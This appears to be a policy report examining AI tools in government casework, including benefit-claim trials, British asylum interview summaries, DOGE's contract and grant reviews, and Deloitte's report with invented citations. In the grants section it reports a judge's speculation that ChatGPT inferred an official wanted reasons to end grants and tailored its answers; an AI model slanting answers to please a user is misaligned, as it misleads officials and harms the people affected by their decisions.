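The Colorado tool drafts follow-up questions to a claimant or former employer and leaves the decision on the claim to the adjudicator. Magesh and colleagues tested it on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. They gave each claim to four of eight adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Every adjudicator alternated weekly between working with and without the tool. The researchers could therefore compare each adjudicator's work under both conditions, which was important in such a small trial because adjudicators differ so much from one another.

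The adjudicators produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the agency's quality-assurance team and senior management read pairs of drafts for the same claim and chose the one they thought better to send. They did not know whether a person, the model or both had written each draft. Some pairs included the questions the agency had sent when it first handled the claim, or an unedited draft from the model.

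| Drafts compared | Reviewers' preference | Pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool and without it | No clear preference | 750 | 0.37 |
| Model's unedited draft and questions originally sent | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Trial draft without the tool and questions originally sent | Trial draft 56%, original 26% | 105 | 0.001 |
| With the tool and model's unedited draft | Strong preference for the adjudicator's version | 202 | below 0.001 |

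The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the reviewers had no real preference. A value of 0.1 is suggestive but does not meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

The tool did not save time either. Adjudicators using it finished four seconds sooner on average, which could easily be chance. They finished some simple claims faster, but on complicated ones editing the draft took up the time saved. They also asked slightly more questions, 4.3 instead of 3.8, which makes a little more work for claimants. They sent questions in 87% of claims with or without the tool, so it did not lead them to contact more claimants.

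A satisfaction survey alone would have supported buying the tool. All eight adjudicators called it very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly, though only half thought it saved them time.

Comparing the model's drafts with old files, as a vendor might, would overstate the model's benefit. The drafts tended to be better than the questions the agency had sent in the past, but so did the questions that adjudicators in the trial wrote without the model. These adjudicators may have been better than average, since managers had helped to choose them. They also had no backlog and knew that someone was studying their work. Any of these could explain why they did better than the agency's staff had under normal pressure.

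Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. This overstates the result, because reviewers preferred the drafts of unaided adjudicators to the model's own. The researchers also conclude that the model would probably help when an agency has to hire many new people quickly, which is plausible, but the trial did not include new recruits or a backlog.

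Some evidence that the tool helps weaker adjudicators comes from two who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated the drafts these two wrote without the tool well below their colleagues' drafts. With the tool, the two adjudicators asked roughly one more question per claim, and the gap disappeared. A tool that brought weaker staff up to the standard of the rest would make results depend less on which adjudicator handles a claim. However, this finding rests on only two people, whom the researchers grouped by what they said about the tool. A trial with newly hired staff would be a much better test.

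Magesh and colleagues also report no evidence of automation bias. Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and discarded it completely in 1% of cases, and their edits improved it. These results suggest that the adjudicators made an effort, but, like an override rate, they don't measure how many of the model's mistakes were caught, because the researchers did not plant errors. The claims were old, so nobody answered the questions, and the trial cannot show whether a better draft leads to a better decision.

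### From the trials to a working benefits office

The Los Angeles trial is the better evidence on how wrong advice affects staff, but its participants were advisers, not state eligibility workers. State eligibility workers have more training on SNAP and deal with fewer programmes, according to Gosciak and colleagues, so they would probably do better without a chatbot than the advisers did. By the break-even rule, they would need a more accurate chatbot than the advisers did, so a product that helps a charity could make a state office's work worse. The Colorado result fits this explanation, since the tool there offered help with a task that experienced staff already did well.

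Wrong answers also have different consequences in the two settings, because a family that an adviser wrongly turns away may never apply, whereas a household that a state worker wrongly refuses can ask for a hearing. Developers are now building tools for state workers. Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that designs software for public services, announced in May that it would design, test and deploy tools based on Anthropic's Claude models for the government caseworkers who administer SNAP.

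The trial's multiple-choice questions were simpler than real casework. The Los Angeles caseworkers always had the right answer in front of them and already had the relevant facts about the client. In an office, both they and the chatbot would have to work out which facts matter and ask for them. Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the trial, ran that chatbot on the study's 89 questions. It got 85% right as multiple choice and 76% as open questions. Its wrong open answers often dwelt on minor points and did not answer the question. On the trial's regression line, a chatbot that is right 76% of the time would raise the average caseworker's accuracy from 49% to about 65%, which is a large gain but well below the 76% that caseworkers reached with the best suggestions.

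Staff also have to decide to use a chatbot, whereas the trial put a suggestion next to every question. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot of a chatbot built by Nava, with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used it, entering an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use fell over time. The paper's summary also reports a 40% average improvement in accuracy, but this is the relative gain in the randomised trial, where caseworkers went from 49% to about 70%, and not a result from the pilot. Some of Nava's staff helped to write the evaluation.

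A bigger gap in the evidence is the effect of machine summaries of claims files. Neither trial gave staff such summaries, which asylum caseworkers in Britain now get. The Colorado adjudicators read real claims, but they saw the claimant's and employer's own statements. Neither trial tested what happens when officials work from a summary that leaves out the fact on which a claim depends.

The age of the models matters more for Colorado than for Los Angeles. Magesh and colleagues trained a small model from 2024 on 46,000 examples of past work. A current frontier model might draft better questions, though it could only show an improvement if the staff left room for one. The Los Angeles researchers set the chatbot's accuracy themselves, so their results do not depend on how good GPT-4o was. However, the way staff respond may have changed since 2025. A quarter of the participants had never used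 a chatbot, and people who use one every day may trust it more. A newer model's mistakes may also be harder to spot than GPT-4o's.

### How well current models know the rules

The break-even rule makes the accuracy of real chatbots important, and several tests in 2026 measured it. The broadest is *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), for which the testing company Vals AI built 459 SNAP scenarios. SNAP experts checked the grading criteria, and the published results cover 230 of the scenarios. The general-purpose models in the test could search the web and talk to a simulated applicant. On 12 October 2026 the best of them, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.9%, and Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 74.9%. Many others scored between 55% and 70%.

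Letting the models ask follow-up questions helped far more than letting them search the web. In the June results, the average score was 28.2% when a model had to answer immediately from memory, 32.7% with web search, 52.7% with a conversation and 58.4% with both. Applicants who ask whether they qualify rarely mention every fact that matters, and a good interviewer asks for the rest. The size of the effect depends on the grading, however. In the benchmark's archived first version, Vals AI found that a conversation and a search each added only about seven points.

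Models did badly when the answer depended on a local office's procedures, which states often do not publish. They also struggled with recent changes in the law, such as new limits on immigrants' eligibility, and with questions that combine several rules about income and household members.

Vals AI's conclusion that nobody should trust these models with benefits guidance needs a comparison with caseworkers or helpline staff, but none of them answered the benchmark's questions. The Los Angeles advisers scored 49% on a different and deliberately hard test, so a model that scores 77% on the benchmark could be better or worse than the person it would advise. Speed is a clearer obstacle. Claude Opus 5 needed about 30 minutes of working time per question, which is too slow for a caseworker with a client on the phone. Gemini 3.8 Flash took just over three minutes and scored 65.3%.

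Income limits deserve special attention because a wrong one can look exactly like a right one. In 2024, Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested the chatbots of the time on questions about SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Answers about income scored lowest of all the topics tested on whether they were current and specific to the state.

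Newer models still get many of these limits wrong when they answer from memory. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three Medicaid income limits in every state and the District of Columbia. The models gave the right limit for pregnant women and infants in 48% to 68% of responses, and for parents in only 21% to 28%. Some of the wrong answers were out of date, and others were another state's limit. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit for infants in New Mexico. Each model answered 153 questions twice. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current limit both times on 25 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10.

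A caseworker would find such an error hard to notice, because the figure is real and the model may give the same answer if asked again. Feng ran both models without web search and with little or no reasoning, so the test doesn't measure how a chatbot performs when it looks up the state's manual. The result is a good reason to require that lookup.

A model that finds the right rule may still apply it wrongly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gave models official rules and asked whether a person was eligible. On the English-language requirement for British citizenship, which people can meet in several ways, all the frontier models tested got every case right. GPT-5 nano, a much cheaper model, got 48.8% right, no better than chance. The paper's main argument is that even frontier models can fail when one exception depends on another. An agency choosing a cheaper model should therefore test it on the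 agency's own rules, including unusual cases.

### Whether citations would help

The suggestions in the Los Angeles trial came without sources, whereas Nava's live chatbot quotes the policy manual and links to it. Staff who can check the rule might catch more wrong suggestions and accept more correct ones, which would ease both problems the trial found. Gosciak and colleagues say they are studying whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy.

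Some indirect evidence comes from experiments with a chatbot that analyses records of events over time. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated the chatbot's wrong statements as less accurate when it cited the steps behind them than when it gave no explanation. Explanations tended to raise the ratings of correct statements. An agency would want these opposite effects, because a general rise or fall in trust would have moved both ratings in the same direction.

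The result may not carry over to benefits work. The participants were not caseworkers, they rated statements rather than making decisions, and some of the errors were obvious. The citations also pointed to steps in a data analysis rather than paragraphs of a regulation. A caseworker might take a link to the official manual as proof without opening it. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier work in which citations increased people's trust in a model's answers, and more trust helps only when the answers are right.

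Checking also takes time. The Los Angeles caseworkers spent less than 40 seconds on a typical question, and 37% failed the attention check. In an office with a long queue, many would probably not follow a link to a manual of several hundred pages. Quoting the deciding sentence beside the answer would make checking quicker, but it would not help if the model quoted the general rule and left out the exception. Researchers could test whether quotations help by repeating the Los Angeles trial with and without them, and including wrong suggestions that quote a real but irrelevant rule.

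## Language models in live casework: British asylum tools and American benefit claims

Since April 2026, a language model has summarised claimants' interviews for the British caseworkers who decide asylum claims. Neither the Los Angeles nor the Colorado trial tested this kind of summary. Since July 2025, caseworkers have also had a chatbot that searches official notes on conditions in other countries. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested both tools on real cases before introducing them and has since checked some of the summaries.

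### The 2024 pilots

The summary tool condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, so that a caseworker can get back into a case quickly. The policy search tool answers typed questions about a country by summarising the relevant notes. Both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report on a six-month investigation by digital-rights campaigners at Open Rights Group.

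The Home Office tried each tool in two offices that had staff available. Some caseworkers used the tool, a smaller group worked without it, and all logged their own cases. The figures below come from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
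| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue to use it | 65% | 54% |

Summaries saved caseworkers 23 minutes per transcript, or 32% of the usual time, so they spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript without a summary and 49 minutes with one. Policy search saved them about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes while they wrote the decision. These figures are rough because staff reported their own times and the offices were not typical of the whole service.

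Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it, and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. In a survey afterwards, six of the 26 users who replied (23%) said they were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. Critics and ministers have both quoted the percentage, despite the small sample. A more useful complaint was that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. Caseworkers who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, and some said they saved little time as a result.

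Reviewers also checked the quality of a sample of decisions from both groups and found a similar share acceptable. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions, but the pilot was too small to support this. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points either way, assuming that about half of decisions normally pass. They checked only some of the cases, so the actual margin was wider, and the tool could have made one decision in ten unacceptable without the check detecting it.

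The pilot's result also applies only to summaries that specialists had already screened. Caseworkers today usually get the model's summaries without that check.

### Checks since the rollout

The summary tool was due in all offices by January 2026, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, but it became operational only on 27 April. Earlier that month, an MP asked for the tools' error rates. The responsible minister replied with figures of 9% and 23% from the pilot (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*), but the second figure measures users' confidence, not errors.

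The first results from live use were released in a freedom-of-information response, which Illingworth (2026) quotes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Between April and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45. The other 19 neither passed nor failed, probably because the specialists flagged them for another look. Of 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed.

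How bad this is depends on which figures one uses. The last column of the next table gives the 95% interval, the range of true failure rates that fit the sample reasonably well. For the first row, the standard error is √(0.222 × 0.778 ÷ 203), or about 2.9 percentage points, and the interval extends roughly twice that far on each side of 22%.

| Way of counting | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
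| First check, all summaries | 45 of 203 | 22% | 16% to 28% |
| First check, only those with a clear result | 45 of 184 | 24% | 18% to 31% |
| Second review as the final word | 30 of 203 | 15% | 10% to 20% |

Even the lowest rate is above the pilot's 9%. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise to 22%, but could almost explain a rise to 15%. The specialists used different criteria in the pilot, so part of the rise may come from that change. All three intervals depend on the specialists having picked the summaries at random. If they mostly picked cases that already looked doubtful, the true rate would be lower.

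The marking rules probably make the 22% too low. The form has five criteria, but a summary fails only if the specialist finds it unhelpful for getting oriented in the case or scores it 2 or below for consistency. Relevance, which covers whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, is scored but cannot fail a summary. Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that the police detained her twice and that an officer threatened to kill her the second time. A summary that mentions only the first detention could pass, because it may contain no false statement and still give a fair idea of the case. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to withdraw a summary. The 22% may therefore leave out some of the faults most likely to change a decision.

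Open Rights Group stresses that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that this is a share of an estimated 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The estimate is four times the monthly average of 17,515 cases. But the tool was in use for only a few days in April, and some cases may not have had a summary, so the share checked may be higher. It would be 1% if the tool produced 20,000 summaries.

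The share of summaries sampled matters less for the estimate than for the people whose summaries nobody checked. A random sample of 203 is about equally precise whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000. But at a failure rate of 22%, about 4,400 summaries would be faulty among 20,000, and about 15,500 among 70,000.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth rightly does not treat the low number as evidence that the summaries are good. Caseworkers either noticed faults and did not report them or did not notice them, and the department cannot tell which from the inbox. Australian officials likewise could not tell from their low complaint count that Robodebt was failing.

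Policy search gets even less checking. On 28 April, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. Electronic Immigration Network reported that by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

The Home Office argues that a faulty summary can do little damage because caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide, and the tool cannot decide a claim. Quality checkers also ask whether the caseworker considered every document the claimant submitted. In October 2026 a spokesperson repeated that caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to find their way around interview records and policy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). If every caseworker reads the whole transcript carefully, a fact missing from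 the summary should not be lost.

That is hard to reconcile with the time savings, which the Home Office measured on the transcript review itself. If a 50-page transcript used to take 72 minutes, a caseworker reading at the same pace for 49 minutes would reach page 34. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the record.

A caseworker who returns to a case weeks after the interview may read the transcript faster with a summary, or read it once instead of twice. Pilot users described the summary as a refresher. But a caseworker who reads faster because they already know the story is also more likely to skim past a detail that the summary left out. The Home Office could learn more by recording how long caseworkers keep a transcript open and which pages they reach.

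The department's evidence against over-reliance is weak because it comes from users' own accounts. None of the 11 people interviewed about the summary tool felt that it had influenced their decisions. But the airline pilots in the false engine-fire experiment misjudged their own caution, and users are even less likely to report the effect of a fact that the summary left out.

Quality checks may not reveal the problem either. A caseworker who never noticed the second detention will write a coherent letter about the first. The checker can find the mistake only by reading the transcript closely. Illingworth notes that the monthly quality check does not cover the summary, so nobody would routinely trace the mistake to its source.

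The savings have not shown up in the department's output either. Electronic Immigration Network reports that an Open Rights Group analysis found the monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. These figures don't show that the tools slow work down, because the backlog and the size of the workforce also affect them. But ministers cannot point to faster decisions as proof that the pilot's savings carried over.

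### What the borders inspector found

Caseworkers need time and experience to catch a model's mistakes, and the asylum offices were short of both. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the chief inspector of borders and immigration (Tuckett, 2026), covers June to December 2025, before the Home Office rolled out the summary tool nationally. Its findings therefore describe the offices before the rollout and cannot show the tool's effect.

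The Home Office wants at least 75% of sampled decisions to be satisfactory. Inspectors calculated that 54% met that standard in the year to October 2025. The department's own figure was 62%, and inspectors could not reconcile the two. In about 6% of sampled decisions, reviewers thought the outcome was probably wrong or found a serious failure in an area such as safeguarding. In a survey of 252 caseworkers, 84% said senior managers put quantity first, and 2% said they put quality first.

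Staff turnover was also high. From April 2024 to May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. If that rate continues and new and experienced staff are equally likely to leave, about a third of the caseworkers employed in April 2026 will still be there two years later. Most of those who replace the rest will never have done the job without summaries. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised the same concern about newer workers in Allegheny County.

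The transcript can itself be incomplete, and even a perfect summary of it will lack whatever the claimant had no chance to say. Managers expected interviews to take two hours, but more than half ran over, and over three quarters of the caseworkers surveyed disagreed that two hours was enough. Inspectors found that some caseworkers asked claimants to keep their answers short or did not explore important facts. The Home Office told inspectors that it had allowed interviews of up to three hours since November 2024.

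These findings could also support using the tools. A tired recruit with a 50-page transcript may miss more than GPT-4o does, and the Home Office thought policy search would be particularly helpful to new staff. To show that the summaries leave claimants better off, the Home Office would have to know how often caseworkers overlook an important fact without a summary. The pilot did not measure this, so the 22% failure rate cannot be compared with a rate for unaided caseworkers.

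Inspectors found that the effectiveness and reliability of policy search "were varied". Caseworkers surveyed in the summer of 2025 gave a similar picture. Of the 138 who rated the accuracy of the AI tools they had used, 72 agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 21 disagreed. Only 55 of 137 agreed that the tools had made them more productive, and 38 disagreed, which is less favourable than one would expect from a saving of 37 minutes per case.

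Inspectors also found evidence that staff had used Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. The department does not permit Copilot for either purpose, and managers said they had dealt with these instances. In the survey, 38 caseworkers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones, but the published results do not include the tools' names or uses. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* confirms that the department logs the questions caseworkers put to policy search, but that log will not include what they type into other chatbots.

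An appeal case shows what unapproved use might lead to. The Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman who feared that her husband would kill her, citing a July 2021 country policy note on the protection available to women like her. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, the judge could not find any such note and suspected that AI had helped to draft the refusal. The judge's suspicion does not prove that a model invented the note, and nothing links the case to the official search tool. The mistake came to light because the judge could check whether the cited note existed. If the letter had cited a real note but left out the passage about women in her position, someone would have had to read the whole note to find the problem.

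The department also cannot easily learn from appeals. After it changed its casework system, it could not tell offices how appeals against their decisions had ended, a problem it expected to fix by the end of 2025. Until caseworkers and managers get those results, refusals that repeatedly overlook the same kind of fact could continue for a long time.

### What claimants and outsiders can see

Claimants may correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that a model wrote one. In the same ministerial answer, it says that it does not give claimants details of its processes or tools and that AI has not changed this. The policy keeps the summary from the person most likely to notice a missing fact. A woman whose second detention had been left out, for example, would probably notice at once. The policy may also be unlawful, according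 to a barristers' opinion for Open Rights Group that another Electronic Immigration Network article covers.

Neither tool appears on the government's register of algorithms, and the Home Office told Illingworth's sources that it was completing the records retrospectively. The department has not published the instructions it gives the summary model. In a briefing for parliamentary debates, Alsherif and Deen (2026) call on it to register the tools and publish its data-protection and equality assessments in full.

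The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny's account of WIRED's reporting, the borders inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for next year, though it would not confirm that it was considering the tools. An inspector could compare the summaries with the transcripts and the decisions, which the campaigners cannot do.

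### Veterans' and disability claims in the United States

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compensates veterans for injuries and illnesses connected with their service. Since 2021 it has used software called Automated Decision Support for certain conditions, beginning with high blood pressure. The software gathers relevant evidence from a veteran's medical records and presents it to a claims processor, the government caseworker who decides the claim. Officials say that AI will not replace these processors (Robles 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

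Gathering evidence can go wrong in much the same way as summarising an interview. VA pays compensation in steps, and a veteran can reach the first step for high blood pressure if the lower number in their readings is predominantly 100 or more. A veteran might have three readings with a lower number in the low 90s in VA's own records and five with a lower number above 100 in letters from a private doctor, so five of the eight meet the threshold. If the software collects only VA's readings, the processor will see none that meet it and may refuse compensation, even though every figure collected is correct.

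Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of Congress, said in July 2026 that some VA employees report incorrect information from claims-processing technology. This is a reason to investigate but weak evidence about how often the tools fail. Her account is second-hand and came during a political dispute about staffing. Employees can also report only the errors they notice, so their complaints probably include more wrong facts than missing ones. Staffing also matters because a processor with more claims to decide has less time to compare the collected evidence with the file.

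The Social Security Administration, which pays federal disability benefits, has built tools for two stages of a claim. IMAGEN helps staff find relevant passages in medical files, so it can influence what they read. Insight checks appeal judges' draft decisions and flags possible errors, such as a reference to an occupation code that does not exist. The agency developed both tools before the current generation of language models, so their results are weak evidence of how a modern chatbot would perform.

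Insight is still a useful contrast to the British summaries because it runs after someone has read the evidence and drafted a decision, so it cannot steer the first reading of the file. The judge can also verify a flag quickly by looking up the code, so a false alarm wastes little time. But Insight can lead to omission errors, for example if the judge overlooked a medical report and the software did not flag it.

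### What a model missed in child-welfare notes

Officials often have to judge what a series of events means, and a summary can report each event correctly without helping them do so. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, working with practitioners at a large Canadian child-welfare agency. The practitioners feared that some families stayed under supervision longer than necessary.

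In the first month of continuing supervision, a caseworker and the family draw up a service plan that lists goals, activities to achieve them and the reasons for each. The caseworker then writes regular notes on visits, phone calls and services. The researchers wanted to know whether software could track progress towards the goals from these notes. Because the notes are highly sensitive, they used tools that ran locally, including Meta's language model Llama 3.1.

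The researchers first used BERTopic, a program that groups similar passages, to find themes shared by the plans and the notes. Then they asked the language model to identify notes containing information about a family's goals, and labelled the same notes by hand to check its answers. Finally, the model identified which themes appeared in the notes.

Moon and colleagues found that such tools could signal progress on a case or a departure from the plan, which might help a caseworker notice a gap. The tools failed to detect developments that call for a social worker's training and judgement, where practitioners most wanted help. In one example from the paper, the goal is for a child to grow up in a home where the parents handle conflict in a healthy way, and the matching activity is for a parent to learn to control his anger. A note that he attended a course is easy to connect with the plan.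 But a caseworker may have to judge whether the home is now safe from several visits, with no note that states the answer.

The study is good evidence of the gap between finding relevant text and understanding a case, but it does not show how caseworkers would decide with such a tool, because the researchers analysed existing notes. A current frontier model would probably follow a family's history better than Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, but the agency's data rules might not allow its use.

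The asylum summaries have a similar problem. A claim may depend on two conflicting dates that appear thirty pages apart, or on an explanation that makes sense only alongside an earlier answer. A model can report both statements accurately without connecting them. The Home Office's consistency test might not catch this, because each sentence in the summary would match the transcript.

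## Analysts and procurement staff: errors in reports, contracts and grants

A person refused asylum knows about the decision and can appeal, but nobody is in that position when a government report cites a study that does not exist. Companies and scholars notice when the state cancels their contract or grant, but they may never learn that a language model helped select it for cancellation.

A single badly worded prompt can also do more damage than one careless caseworker, because an official may run it over thousands of files. Many of the resulting errors then share a cause, as they do when a rule is coded wrongly.

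### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, handled part of the review at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then ran. Lavingia used AI to write the code for a tool that flagged contracts, and finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged.

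The tool gave an OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, and asked it to extract details such as the total value. It then gave the model the same text and asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel. The main test was whether the contract directly supported patient care. The prompt did not explain how VA works or which services the law requires.

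The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It sometimes had an outdated version of the contract or picked an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were in a public database, so nobody needed a model to find them. Anyone who sorted the list should also have noticed the identical values.

In its analysis of the prompts, ProPublica describes a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model marked every requested detail "not found", then treated the contract as administrative support and flagged it for cancellation. The tool flagged more than 500 other contracts because VA staff could supposedly do the work, at a time when VA had a hiring freeze. Lavingia's team had added clarifications to the prompt after earlier mistakes, but only for cases in which the model had flagged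 too few contracts.

A current frontier model could read each contract in full and would probably get most of the values right. Someone would still need to tell it what counts as supporting patient care.

The effect of the list is much less certain. Lavingia says that he gave it to VA staff with the flagged contracts at the top, that they corrected the wrong values, and that no contract ended without human review. VA says its experts reviewed each decision several times. ProPublica found that VA had cancelled at least two dozen flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. That is about 1% of the more than 2,000 contracts on the list, and VA said it had ended 0.8% of all its contracts (nearly 600 of 76,000), so the known cancellations do not show that a flag made cancellation more likely. VA would not give Congress the details, so the true number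 of flagged contracts it cancelled may be much higher.

It is also unclear how thorough the human review was. Before Lavingia arrived, VA employees sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters. Many employees could not see who made the final decision.

### Humanities grants and ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds research, books and archives. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, and scholars' organisations sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed the process from sworn testimony, emails and spreadsheets.

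Trump had ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each grant made under President Biden as low, medium, high or "N/A" for its connection to DEI and related topics. In March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, began their own review, but neither read the grant applications. Fox looked for more grants to end among those staff had marked N/A. He gave ChatGPT the short descriptions from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", requiring a yes or no with an explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. He submitted 1,162 descriptions, according to the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*.

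The words "at all" allowed even a very weak connection to count. ChatGPT classed a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities as DEI because the industry had influenced municipal officials. It also classed a plan to digitise old medical books with movable flaps as DEI, supposedly because the plan promoted inclusivity in digitisation. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to end grants. That is speculation, and the wording of the question could explain many of the answers. Researchers could test the effect of the wording by giving the same model the same descriptions with a neutral question and a definition of DEI.

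Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in one spreadsheet, where ChatGPT's explanations appeared as a "DEI Rationale". Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, received the list without being told that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He still noticed that some made no sense, and on 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose rationale showed no DEI component. McDonald lacked the authority to correct the errors himself, and he acknowledged in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE sent the termination letters with his name typed at the bottom.

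The letters cited general reasons, such as the agency's new priorities. The historian of the plastics industry could not tell from such a letter that ChatGPT had linked the project to DEI, and so could not dispute that link.

ChatGPT may have made little difference to the number of cancellations. Only about 40 Biden-era grants survived, and McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". Fox had already sorted grants using keywords such as "melting pot" and "equality". He and Cavanaugh had also made clear that they wanted to end grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not they involved DEI. A more accurate model might have linked fewer grants to DEI, but the other grants might still have been cancelled.

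The government first gave the court a record of 27 documents on the decision, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, it produced about 3,700 more. In May 2026 she ruled that the mass termination was unconstitutional and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry it out. The government must withdraw the letters but does not have to pay the grants immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

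### Deloitte's report on welfare compliance

Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 for an independent review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, the benefits system that had applied outdated law. The 237-page report cost about US$290,000, according to Fortune (2025).

The department agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code, but the known errors came from other uses of AI. In a letter that the Australian Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained that, shortly before delivering the report, its staff had used generative AI to shorten a court-case summary they had already prepared and to complete draft citations and format them to match a style guide. Deloitte's in-house tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were already old models by then.

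Completing a citation means supplying whatever is missing, even though both tasks sound clerical. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five different pages. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney, the former tribunal member who had ruled against averaging in Robodebt. The academic who spotted the errors complained that the report cited this article in support of principles of software design, when Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on benefits. The shortened summary of Deanna Amato's Robodebt lawsuit also contained errors. Paoli (2025) reports that the document included an invented quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

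Deloitte's internal review corrected some of the AI tools' errors and missed others. The department published the report, and in August 2025 a journalist passed on the academic's complaint.

Deloitte then told the finance department that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. But the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025) includes a reply from Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, who wrote that Deloitte had blamed poor transcription and never mentioned AI. She asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

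Deloitte says the corrections do not affect its findings. This may be true, since much of the work was an analysis of code, and no finding could have been based on the nonexistent book the report cited. But a reader checking a claim that cited the book would not know what the claim was really based on.

Similar references have since appeared in funding notices that the US health department published in June 2026. The notices required programmes for preventing teenage pregnancy to teach "body literacy", or an understanding of how a healthy body works. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) examines the seven articles cited in support. Two do not exist, and three are credited to journals that never published them. The closest real articles do not support the claims either. One is a study of infections among adults with several partners, but the notices cited it on adolescents'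 decisions. In August a federal judge called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", and HealthDay reports that his order spared the plaintiffs' grants for now. Nobody has proved that officials used AI. Newer models with web access should invent fewer references, but software that only checks whether an article exists would not catch a real study of adults cited for a claim about adolescents.

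### Evaluating tenders

An error in a tender evaluation can hurt one company and help another, because bids compete. Suppose two bids deserve 82 and 80 points out of 100, but an invented weakness lowers the better bid's score by 3 points. The company with the worse bid then wins. If the bids had deserved 90 and 80, the same error would not have changed the winner.

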